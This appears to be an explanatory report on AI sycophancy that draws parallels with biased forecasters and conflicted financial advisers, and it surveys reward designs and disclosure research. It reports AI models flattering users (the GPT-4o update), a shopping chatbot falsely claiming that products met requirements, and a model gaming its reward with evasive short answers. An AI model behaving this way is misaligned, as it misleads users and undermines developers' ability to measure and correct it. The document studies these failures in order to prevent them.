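Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, worked out how much such a contest distorts forecasts. In their model, all forecasters share a starting estimate and each has private research. If the shared estimate of economic growth is 2%, one forecaster's research points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, that forecaster's honest forecast is 3%.

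Now suppose that many forecasters compete and the closest one wins. A forecast slightly above 3% is almost as likely to be exactly right, because the forecaster's probabilities are nearly flat around their peak. But it has fewer rivals, since the others' forecasts cluster around 2%. If τ is the precision of the private research and ν that of the shared estimate, the weights on the research are

honest weight = τ / (τ + ν)

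contest weight = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

With equal precision, the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the forecast from 3% to 3.24%.

A forecaster who wants to look well informed can have the opposite incentive. If clients take forecasts at face value, they can infer from a forecast of 3% that the forecaster's research pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so would rather appear to have found 3%, which means publishing 2.5%. Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecasts at face value, and in equilibrium the forecasts become less precise instead of shaded toward 2%. If clients commit in advance to judging each forecaster by squared error, forecasters again do best by reporting honestly.

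Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tended to turn out too high and low ones too low, as the contest theory predicts. Forecasters who sincerely overrate their own research would produce the same pattern, so this is only modest evidence that forecasters exaggerate strategically. They may have reason to exaggerate even without a formal contest. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2015) points out that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of public attention, which encourages exaggeration.

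Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking a single winner must involve chance to always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They solve this with a lottery in which a forecaster's probability of winning depends on their score relative to the others'. A better forecast always improves the odds, but a worse forecaster can still win. With many independent events, a version that holds one lottery per event almost always gives the prize to the most accurate forecaster.

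An AI developer can run into the same problem when choosing which model to release. If the developer trains many versions and picks the one that scores best on a short test, an overconfident version may win by luck. A longer test makes this less likely. During training, the developer can avoid the problem by rewarding each answer based on its own score.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training already combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

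OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen without any signal becoming more biased. In an invented example, the primary signal scores correcting a false belief 0.5 points above agreeing with it, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 point above correction. If the developer gives the thumbs signal a weight of 0.25, the total reward is 0.25 points higher for correction. At a weight of 0.75, it is 0.25 points higher for agreement. By the formula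 given earlier, with a β of 5, a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time would end up agreeing about 7% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode isn't a clean test of the thumbs signal. It is better evidence about the pre-release tests. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

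The trial with users could not have shown whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering. It relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update rewarded, so either change would probably have produced a good result.

OpenAI promised in its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later said it would also include sycophancy tests in its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users in a trial liked the model.

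The later list of changes did not include dropping the thumbs signal. OpenAI thinks the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including any thumbs-up data is risky. A developer could keep much of the benefit by using thumbs-down ratings to find answers that need investigating, without rewarding the model for a thumbs-up. Someone would still have to separate real faults from corrections the user disliked.

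### Rewards that check the answer

For questions with known answers, a developer can leave approval out of the reward. The usual verifiable reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't, so endorsing a user's false belief gets no reward. Suppose again that a model starts out endorsing such a belief 20% of the time, and that all its corrections are right. Training with this reward would lower the rate to about 8% at a β of 1 and 3% at a β of 2.

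The training questions have to include users' opinions for this to work. A model trained only on mathematics problems with no user opinion attached never loses reward for deferring to someone. The developer can add a user's suggestion to each problem. Some suggestions should be right and others wrong, so that the model can't score well by always disagreeing.

A model that learns to resist user pressure on checkable questions may not resist it on others. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which specialise in step-by-step reasoning. On factual questions, these two were the most resistant to a user's claims of authority. On opinion questions, they scored 0.21 and 0.18 on a measure of hedging and agreement with the user, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the four general-purpose models. The models differ in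 many ways, so this doesn't show that verifiable rewards caused the higher scores.

A simple right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

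In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics problems with such a reward. The model became more accurate but also more overconfident, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A user who gets a wrong answer therefore has little warning that it might be wrong.

### Rewards for stated confidence

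Damani and colleagues combined the check of correctness with the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%. The analyst lost the same 0.09 by exaggerating. The average reward also includes a p² term, where p is the chance of being right, so the model earns more by finding the answer most likely to be right.

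The reward for correctness is essential. Damani and colleagues warn that a model scored only on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no upper limit. If the developer used it instead of the Brier score, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would average a total of about −0.07, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

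Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions with some of the relevant information removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training with a verifiable reward and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, which is a large improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on average still isn't a reliable guide.

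Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward reduced accuracy in their mathematics experiments. The formula describes where training should end up, not how it gets there, so this result doesn't contradict it. While a model is overconfident, a training step that makes correct answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence, and a step that lowers its confidence tends to make correct answers less likely. Ma and colleagues avoided this conflict by having the model state its confidence after its answer and rewarding the two separately. Their model was as accurate as one trained only for correctness, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

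Researchers are still refining these rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. It also describes rewards that favour too much or too little confidence, and models trained on them in experiments tended to develop the corresponding bias. A developer who gets the formula slightly wrong may therefore make a model overconfident or underconfident.

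A confidence reward could teach a model how much weight to give a user's objection. In the earlier example about rice, a model that was 95% sure of its answer should have dropped to about 86% when the user objected without giving a reason. Under the Brier score, staying at 95% would add 0.01 to its average penalty, and dropping to 30% would add 0.32. But the model can learn this only if its training questions include objections. The benchmarks in these two studies test knowledge, reasoning and coding without a user pressing for a particular answer, so the results are evidence about overconfidence but not yet about sycophancy.

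### Ratings after the consequences

People can often judge advice better once they have followed it. In the earlier formula, an adviser leans toward the client with a weight of 1 minus the chance of a later check, so the lean would disappear if the check were certain. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *RLHS* to chatbots that help people shop, choose restaurants and select courses.

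In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three products or none. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had chosen and learned how the choice turned out. A larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes. It also chose the better of two conversations, supplying 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

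The researchers also calculated how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so spending $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

In the simulations, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction while their real results got worse. The chatbot learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. To see whether real people would be misled too, Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5, once before and once after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

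| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

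The direct evidence on sycophancy is weaker. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667. These changes are in the expected direction but small, perhaps because the training covered only shopping.

Simulating outcomes avoids the long wait for real ones. A financial plan may take years to succeed or fail, and by then the developer will have replaced the model. Even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive for false promises, provided that the chatbot's statements are never fed into the simulator, because exaggerating a television's features, for example, then can't improve the simulated outcome.

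An inaccurate simulator can still train a model to give bad advice. If it reproduces a popular misconception about a diet, it will show people doing well on bad advice. The shopping task avoided this problem because a table listed each product's true features, but no such table exists for whether to leave a job or confront a friend. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

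Hindsight can also be one-sided. In the study with real people, those who didn't buy anything got no further information, so they could not rate the chatbot lower for talking them out of a good purchase. A developer using this method should show people what would have happened if they had chosen differently, at least when the simulator can estimate it.

### A penalty on agreement

If nobody can observe or simulate an outcome, the developer can keep the approval-based reward and subtract something for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. The corrected reward for an answer that endorses a false belief is

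reward − λ

and the reward for other answers stays the same. The required penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

In the earlier example, agreeing answers had a reward of 1 and correcting answers had a reward of 0. With β = 1, training raised agreement from 20% to about 40%. Here m₁ = e and m₀ = 1, so the penalty is 1. With the penalty, both kinds of answer get the same reward, and agreement returns to 20%.

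The penalty is harder to choose when agreeing answers have different rewards. In the earlier example of mild and dangerous endorsements, the formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at a β of 1, even though the average reward slightly favoured correction. At a β of 5 it gives 0.38, so the developer has to recalculate the penalty whenever the optimisation pressure changes.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, out of all models that agree no more often than the starting model. The model therefore keeps as much as possible of what it learned from approval. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a starting model that endorses false beliefs 20% of the time will keep doing so unless the developer makes the penalty larger.

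The developer also needs to know which users' beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would push the model to contradict people who are right. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty, which will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

Detecting agreement is the hardest part. An answer can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, and a detector will miss some of these cases. Suppose it misses one in ten of the agreeing answers in the example above, and the penalty is still 1. Agreement then rises from 20% to only 23% at a β of 1, but to 80% at a β of 5, because training makes the undetected endorsements far more common. A detector that works well on ordinary answers can fail badly once a model has been trained against it.

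Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and used the result to choose the best of several answers. This reduced sycophancy, but choosing among existing answers gives a model fewer opportunities to exploit that score than training does.

### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

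A penalty on agreement doesn't distinguish a model that gives in to a user's insistence from one that accepts a user's good argument. Mohsin and colleagues tried to give a model separate rewards for keeping the same answer however strongly the user asserted an opinion and for changing its answer when the evidence changed.

The researchers built 800 groups of prompts about mathematics, physics, and matters of opinion such as politics. Each group had one question and two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. In one group, the question was whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The user always favoured it, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate, while the passage supported either the user's view or the opposite one. The researchers also recorded how a model answered when it was given each passage without pressure from the user.

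A second model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, then scored the answers. The reward had five parts:

- a reward for not contradicting the answer given without pressure
- a reward for supporting that answer
- a further reward for taking the side of the evidence when it went against the user
- a penalty for hedging or endorsing the user's opinion
- for mathematics and physics, extra weight on matching the unpressured answer, which the researchers treated as correct

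The unpressured answer depends on which passage the model has read, so a model can't score well by stubbornly repeating one position.

The researchers first trained models to imitate answers given without pressure and then applied the combined reward. Across seven models, the share of answers in which the model kept its position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. These gains are small because the models rarely changed position to begin with.

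Tests from Sharma and colleagues' earlier work are more informative, because they use forms of pressure that were not in the training data. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 was sycophantic in 71.5% of cases before training and 55.0% afterward. Four other models improved by 16 or 17 percentage points. The reward's effect extended beyond the training prompts, but all five models were still sycophantic in more than half of these cases.

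The improvement did not extend to challenging a false premise in the user's question or to judging the user's conduct. Llama 3.1 also did not improve on matters of opinion when the user described a personal investment in the answer, such as having argued for it for three years. Developers would need separate training examples for these cases, which are common in requests for personal advice.

In an early version of the training, the model also got around the reward by producing very short answers that committed to nothing. The algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt, and these all scored about the same, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers fixed this by adding the imitation stage, keeping the model closer to its starting point, and giving no reward for answers under 60 words.

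The design penalizes the model for endorsing the user's opinion even when the evidence supports that opinion, which could contribute to a model that disagrees too much. It also treats a user's expertise only as pressure, although a real economist's view of a basic income is some evidence. The reward compares each answer with what the model would have said without pressure, so it can preserve the model's existing mistakes on matters of opinion.

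### Using several rewards in one model

A chatbot receives many kinds of questions, so its developer will probably need more than one of these rewards. For factual questions, the developer can check whether answers are correct and score their confidence, using prompts that include both right and wrong suggestions from users. Hindsight ratings suit purchases and short plans, where people soon find out whether the advice worked. For quarrels and moral choices, the developer has to fall back on a penalty or on rewards for resisting pressure, and should have independent people read samples of the highest-scoring answers to find endorsements that the detector missed.

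A developer who combines several rewards has to decide how much each one counts, and a small change in those weights can turn training that reduces sycophancy into training that increases it. Each time a weight changes, the developer should therefore measure how much the combined reward favors agreement before training on it. The test should include questions with no checkable answer, because rewards for correctness can't offset a preference for agreement on those questions.

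## Disclosure, warnings and competition

Changing an adviser's reward requires the cooperation of whoever sets it. When regulators can't get that, they often rely on readers to protect themselves instead. They may require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest, or hope that competition will drive out bad advice. A warning might seem useful to small investors, who took affiliated analysts' recommendations at face value.

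### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether such a warning works. Cain's dissertation, of the same title, gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students each played either an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06.

Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined it closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse one, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. The advisers' pay varied between three groups:

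- **Shared interest:** advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew this.
- **Hidden conflict:** advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimator did not know.
- **Disclosed conflict:** the pay was the same as with the hidden conflict, but a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator about it.

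Advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. Subtracting this estimate from the advice shows how much they knowingly exaggerated.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
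| Gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Estimators moved $2.47 further from the advice, but the advice was $4.00 higher. Estimators earned 21% less than when the conflict was hidden, and advisers earned 24% more.

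The increases in exaggeration and in estimators' errors are statistically significant. The extra discounting is not, and the differences in earnings narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold.

The jars were also a poor choice for the experiment because people tended to underestimate their value. Inflated advice partly corrected this, so an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the truth. The average guess under disclosure was $18.14, close to the jars' true average of $18.16. Individual guesses were nevertheless further off than without disclosure, so an auditor who checked only the average guess would have wrongly concluded that disclosure worked.

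Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for an average of about $190,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The advisers' suggested prices averaged about $204,000 when they shared the estimators' interests, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict of interest and $255,000 when they disclosed the conflict. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

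### Why a warning can fail

Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why disclosure made advisers exaggerate more. Advisers may expect the client to discount their advice, and exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both mechanisms.

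Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population, then 281 million. They first decided whether the answer was above or below a suggested figure, which was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, and another that it came from someone trying to push it down. A third group read that the figure was random, and a fourth that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggested figure strongly affected the answers, but the wording of the warning made no significant difference.

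Other researchers have obtained different results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports an experiment in which deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers did not find deception more acceptable after a disclosure, which counts against moral licensing. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminded advisers of the norms they associated with the setting, so it reduced bias where they thought clients came first and increased it where they thought self-interest did.

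Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A patient whose doctor discloses a payment from a drug company can't be sure of this. The criticism is fair for experiments in which disclosure improves clients' decisions, but it doesn't explain Sah's finding that the advice itself sometimes improved. Disclosure is probably unreliable, since it can help, hurt or do nothing depending on the setting.

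### Clients who comply with advice they distrust

Disclosure can also change how free a client feels to say no. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) asked members of the public to choose between two dice lotteries with small prizes. In a trial without advisers, 98% preferred lottery A. In the main experiment, some advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B. Choosers could see all the prizes, so they didn't need the adviser's knowledge.

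The share of choosers who picked the worse lottery was 42% when advisers hid this conflict and 76% when they disclosed it. Choosers whose adviser disclosed the conflict and recommended B trusted the advice less, but felt more uncomfortable rejecting it and more pressure to help the adviser. The effect persisted with larger prizes. When the top prize was $50, disclosure raised the share picking the worse lottery from 30% to 75%.

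The researchers then varied who made the disclosure and who was watching.

| How the chooser learned of the conflict | Share picking the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| The adviser disclosed it | 77% |
| The instructions disclosed it, and the adviser knew | 60% |
| The instructions disclosed it, and the adviser did not know | 43% |

Trust was about the same in all three groups, so the differences came from social pressure and not from the information. Privacy also reduced the pressure but did not remove it. In a further experiment, 71% of choosers who had received a disclosure picked the worse lottery in front of the adviser, but only 41% kept that choice when they could revise it alone. When choosers decided privately from the start, 42% picked the worse lottery after a disclosure and 12% without one.

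Clients may also worry that refusing advice will look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found this worry in medical scenarios and in a field experiment with real money. It was weaker when an outside source disclosed the adviser's conflict of interest.

Most of this pressure should be weaker with a chatbot, which loses no prize when a user ignores it. But disclosure can also make an adviser seem more trustworthy, and that problem could easily carry over to chatbots. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect was smaller when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. In *Disclosures About Disclosures*, Taha and Petrocelli (2015) found that people discounted advice more when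 advisers also had to state that the law required the disclosure, perhaps because the disclosure no longer looked like a sign of honesty.

### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In most of these experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) compared that situation with one in which advisers could decline the conflict. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while advisees saw only a small corner of it. Advisees earned $5 for guessing within 10 dots of the right number. Advisers earned $5 if the advisee guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high.

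When advisers could not avoid this arrangement, they exaggerated by an average of 29 dots if it was hidden and 92 if it was disclosed. In the next experiment, advisers could instead choose to earn $5 if the advisee was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% kept the conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose their choice. Average exaggeration was 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it, and the share of accurate advisees rose from 14% to 35%.

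Most of the advisers who gave up the conflict of interest cited ethical reasons, and on average they earned less than those who kept it. Voluntary disclosure also led fewer advisers to accept the conflict. In a third experiment, 39% accepted it without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory, and 23% when disclosure was optional and advisees would learn if the adviser had declined to disclose.

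The developer, rather than the AI model, chooses the reward used in training. A rule requiring developers to publish how much weight they give user ratings might therefore do more good than a warning on each answer, because it could lead them to change the reward before training begins. A company may care less about looking biased than the people in this experiment did, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

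### When a stock loses an analyst

Competition might also improve advice without changing the reward. Its effect is hard to study because analysts choose which stocks to cover. A promising company may attract both more analysts and more optimism, which would hide any benefit from the added competition.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, avoided this problem by studying mergers between brokerages. If both brokerages had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually kept only one, so the stock lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

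Between 1980 and 2005, 15 such mergers affected 948 stocks. Hong and Kacperczyk matched these stocks with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and analyst coverage, then calculated

effect = (affected stocks after − before) − (matched stocks after − before)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that made analysts more optimistic about both groups. Bias in annual earnings forecasts was measured as a percentage of the share price.

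The affected stocks lost about one analyst on average, and bias rose by 0.13 percentage points from a typical level of about 2.8%. On a $50 share, that adds about 6.5 cents to an average error of $1.40. The increase was significant only at the 10% level. But it was nearly as large, and statistically stronger, among analysts at brokerages that had not merged, so the rise did not come from the merged firms keeping their more optimistic staff.

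The effect depended heavily on how many analysts had been covering the stock.

| Analysts before the merger | Increase in bias, as a share of the price | On a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78 points | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17 points | 8.5 cents |
| More than 20 | 0.03 points, not statistically significant | 1.5 cents |

One explanation is that a single independent analyst can force the others to be honest. Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, then little known, who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and others then reported the same bad news. Suppose each analyst has a 10% chance of being someone the company can't influence. With five analysts, the chance of having at least one such person is 41%, and losing one analyst lowers it to 34%. With 21 analysts, losing one lowers it only from 89% to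 88%.

Competition also makes influence more expensive if a company has to win over every analyst to keep bad news quiet.

### When the clients want agreement

Both explanations assume that the pressure comes from the company and that investors want the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, worked out what happens when the readers are the source of the pressure. In their model, readers dislike a newspaper story that departs from the facts, but they also dislike one that contradicts their beliefs. With squared penalties for both, the story readers like best is

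story = w × reader's belief + (1 − w) × facts

This is the same weighted average that described an adviser leaning toward a client. The weight w is a / (a + c), where a measures how much readers want agreement and c measures how much they dislike slanting. If readers care only about accuracy, a is zero and even a monopoly newspaper reports the facts without slant.

Suppose instead that w is 0.3, the facts support a growth forecast of 4%, and every reader believes growth will be 10%. A monopoly newspaper reports 5.8%. Competition from a rival lowers the price of the paper, but both papers keep the same slant and report 5.8%, because either would lose its readers if it moved closer to the facts.

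When readers disagree, competition between newspapers can make the slant worse. Suppose the facts point to zero growth, and readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −10% to 10%. A monopoly newspaper that wants to keep every reader reports zero. Two rival newspapers report −4.5% and 4.5%, although even the most extreme readers would be happiest with −3% or 3%. The rivals move that far apart because readers then see them as less close substitutes, which lets both charge more.

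A chatbot can give each user a different answer, so it doesn't have to favor one side. It could tell the pessimist −3% and the optimist 3%, and a rival that told both zero would please each of them less. Competition between chatbots could therefore preserve sycophancy even if it didn't push the companies toward opposing slants.

Mullainathan and Shleifer find one benefit in rival newspapers with opposite slants. If each newspaper leaves out the facts that don't suit its readers, someone who reads both can recover the full story. Chatbot users don't get this benefit by asking two models the same leading question, since both may lean toward the user. They would do better to ask one model the question twice, from opposite points of view.

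The merger study is therefore weak evidence that competition will reduce sycophancy in chatbots trained on user ratings. In that study, competition limited pressure from a third party, but the pressure on these chatbots comes from their own users, who rated an objective assistant lower than the default one. Competition should work better where users can check the results, as when a programmer runs the code.

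Disclosure may also weaken the effect of reputation on advisers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. Concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice only when the conflict was not disclosed.

### Notices that a model may flatter

The closest AI equivalent to a disclosed conflict is a notice that the model tends to agree with its users. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) proposes that companies clearly disclose this risk and directly notify users who have received harmful sycophantic answers, with specific examples. These proposals have no test results, so the human experiments are the better guide to what a notice would achieve.

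They suggest that a general warning would do little, partly because it doesn't tell users how much to correct. In the earlier weighted-average example, a client who expects 10% growth hears 5.8% from an adviser whose own estimate is 4%. A client who knows that w is 0.3 can work backward to 4%, but one who guesses 0.1 arrives at 5.3%, and one who guesses 0.5 arrives at 1.6%. A chatbot's w also varies by topic and type of request, so no single figure in a notice would be right for every answer.

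A later notice that identifies the wrong answer avoids this problem, but it may come too late for someone who has already acted on the advice. Any notice should probably come from outside the conversation, such as from the app or a regulator, because a model that discloses its own weaknesses may seem more trustworthy.

A notice changes what users believe about the model but not the model itself, so it has no counterpart in reward design. But it could affect later training if the developer keeps collecting ratings from users who have read it. Users who expect flattery might give lower ratings to empty praise, which would improve the reward. Or they might discount ordinary praise and give high ratings only to stronger praise, and training would then reproduce the exaggeration seen in the coin-jar experiment. A developer could find out which happens by comparing ratings from users who did and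 did not see the notice.

### Instructions and neutral questions

More evidence supports telling the model to be objective. In Naveed and Fain's tests, an instruction to put accuracy first cut wrong final answers under repeated pressure by more than half. Such an instruction takes a few lines of text, which a developer can add within hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

It is hard to get people to use such an instruction. A developer who applies it to everyone may lose users to a rival with a more agreeable model. If users have to add it themselves, those who do will mostly be people who already suspect the model of flattering them.

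An instruction given after training doesn't change the reward the model was trained on, so the model still tends to agree whenever the instruction is missing. A developer can make the change last longer by collecting answers the model wrote under the instruction and training it to give them without it. This would be imitation training, and later training on approval could undo it.

Users can also keep their opinions to themselves, as Prendergast's manager should. A user who asks "Does muscle turn into fat without exercise?" gives the model less to agree with than one who adds "I think it does". The table gives a rough estimate of the benefit, based on the Pander Scores that Botas and colleagues measured. It shows the probability the model would give a user who thinks a claim is 80% likely, if it would give a neutral user 50%.

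| Model | Asking a question | Assigning a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50% | 57% |

A neutral question would make little difference in ordinary conversation with the last two models. It would matter more for tasks, but a user who asks for a leaflet promoting a treatment can hardly leave out the premise that the treatment works. These figures are calculated from average scores, not from a test in which users rephrased their own questions.

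Neutral wording also fails when the model already has information about the user's views, as it did from the user profiles in Zhao and colleagues' financial tests, so the user may need to turn off the chatbot's memory too. It doesn't help with a model that praises everyone either. Users should still include their evidence, since a model can't take the label on a poisonous plant into account if the user doesn't mention it.

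When users rephrase a prompt, they remove the cue that triggers the model's agreement. This has no counterpart in reward design, and the model will agree just as readily with the next user who supplies a cue.

### Rankings by user votes

In public rankings such as LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they think is better. These rankings resemble the *Institutional Investor* poll and have the same weakness if voters reward agreement as well as quality.

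A small preference for agreement can change a model's rank. These rankings commonly use a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose agreement raises an answer's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, about the most that any single feature did in Sharma and colleagues' data, and two models are otherwise equal. If only one of them agrees with users, it wins 56% of the votes in which the user has stated a belief, a lead of about 42 points. If users state a belief in a third of all votes, its overall lead is about 14 points. That could decide the order of two closely matched models, but it would not put a poor model in first place.

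A ranking can also influence which version of a model reaches users. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one likely to rank highest is applying best-of-N selection to whole models, with user votes as the reward. The organisers could reduce the damage by publishing a separate ranking for prompts in which the user states no opinion. A model that does much better in the main ranking than in the neutral one would be worth testing for sycophancy.

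## Checking that a remedy worked

A remedy can improve the number that a regulator or developer measures without improving the advice. If an analyst rates three stocks "strong buy", "buy" and "hold", and the firm lowers every rating by one grade, the ratings look less optimistic. But a client who buys the top-rated stock still gets the same stock and the same return.

### Less optimism without better advice

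Guan, Lu and Wong (2012), in *Conflict-of-Interest Reforms and Investment Bank Analysts' Research Biases*, found that investment bank analysts' recommendations became less optimistic after the US reforms of 2002 and 2003. But the recommendations did not become more profitable to follow, and the analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate. Anyone who measured only optimism would have concluded that the reforms had succeeded.

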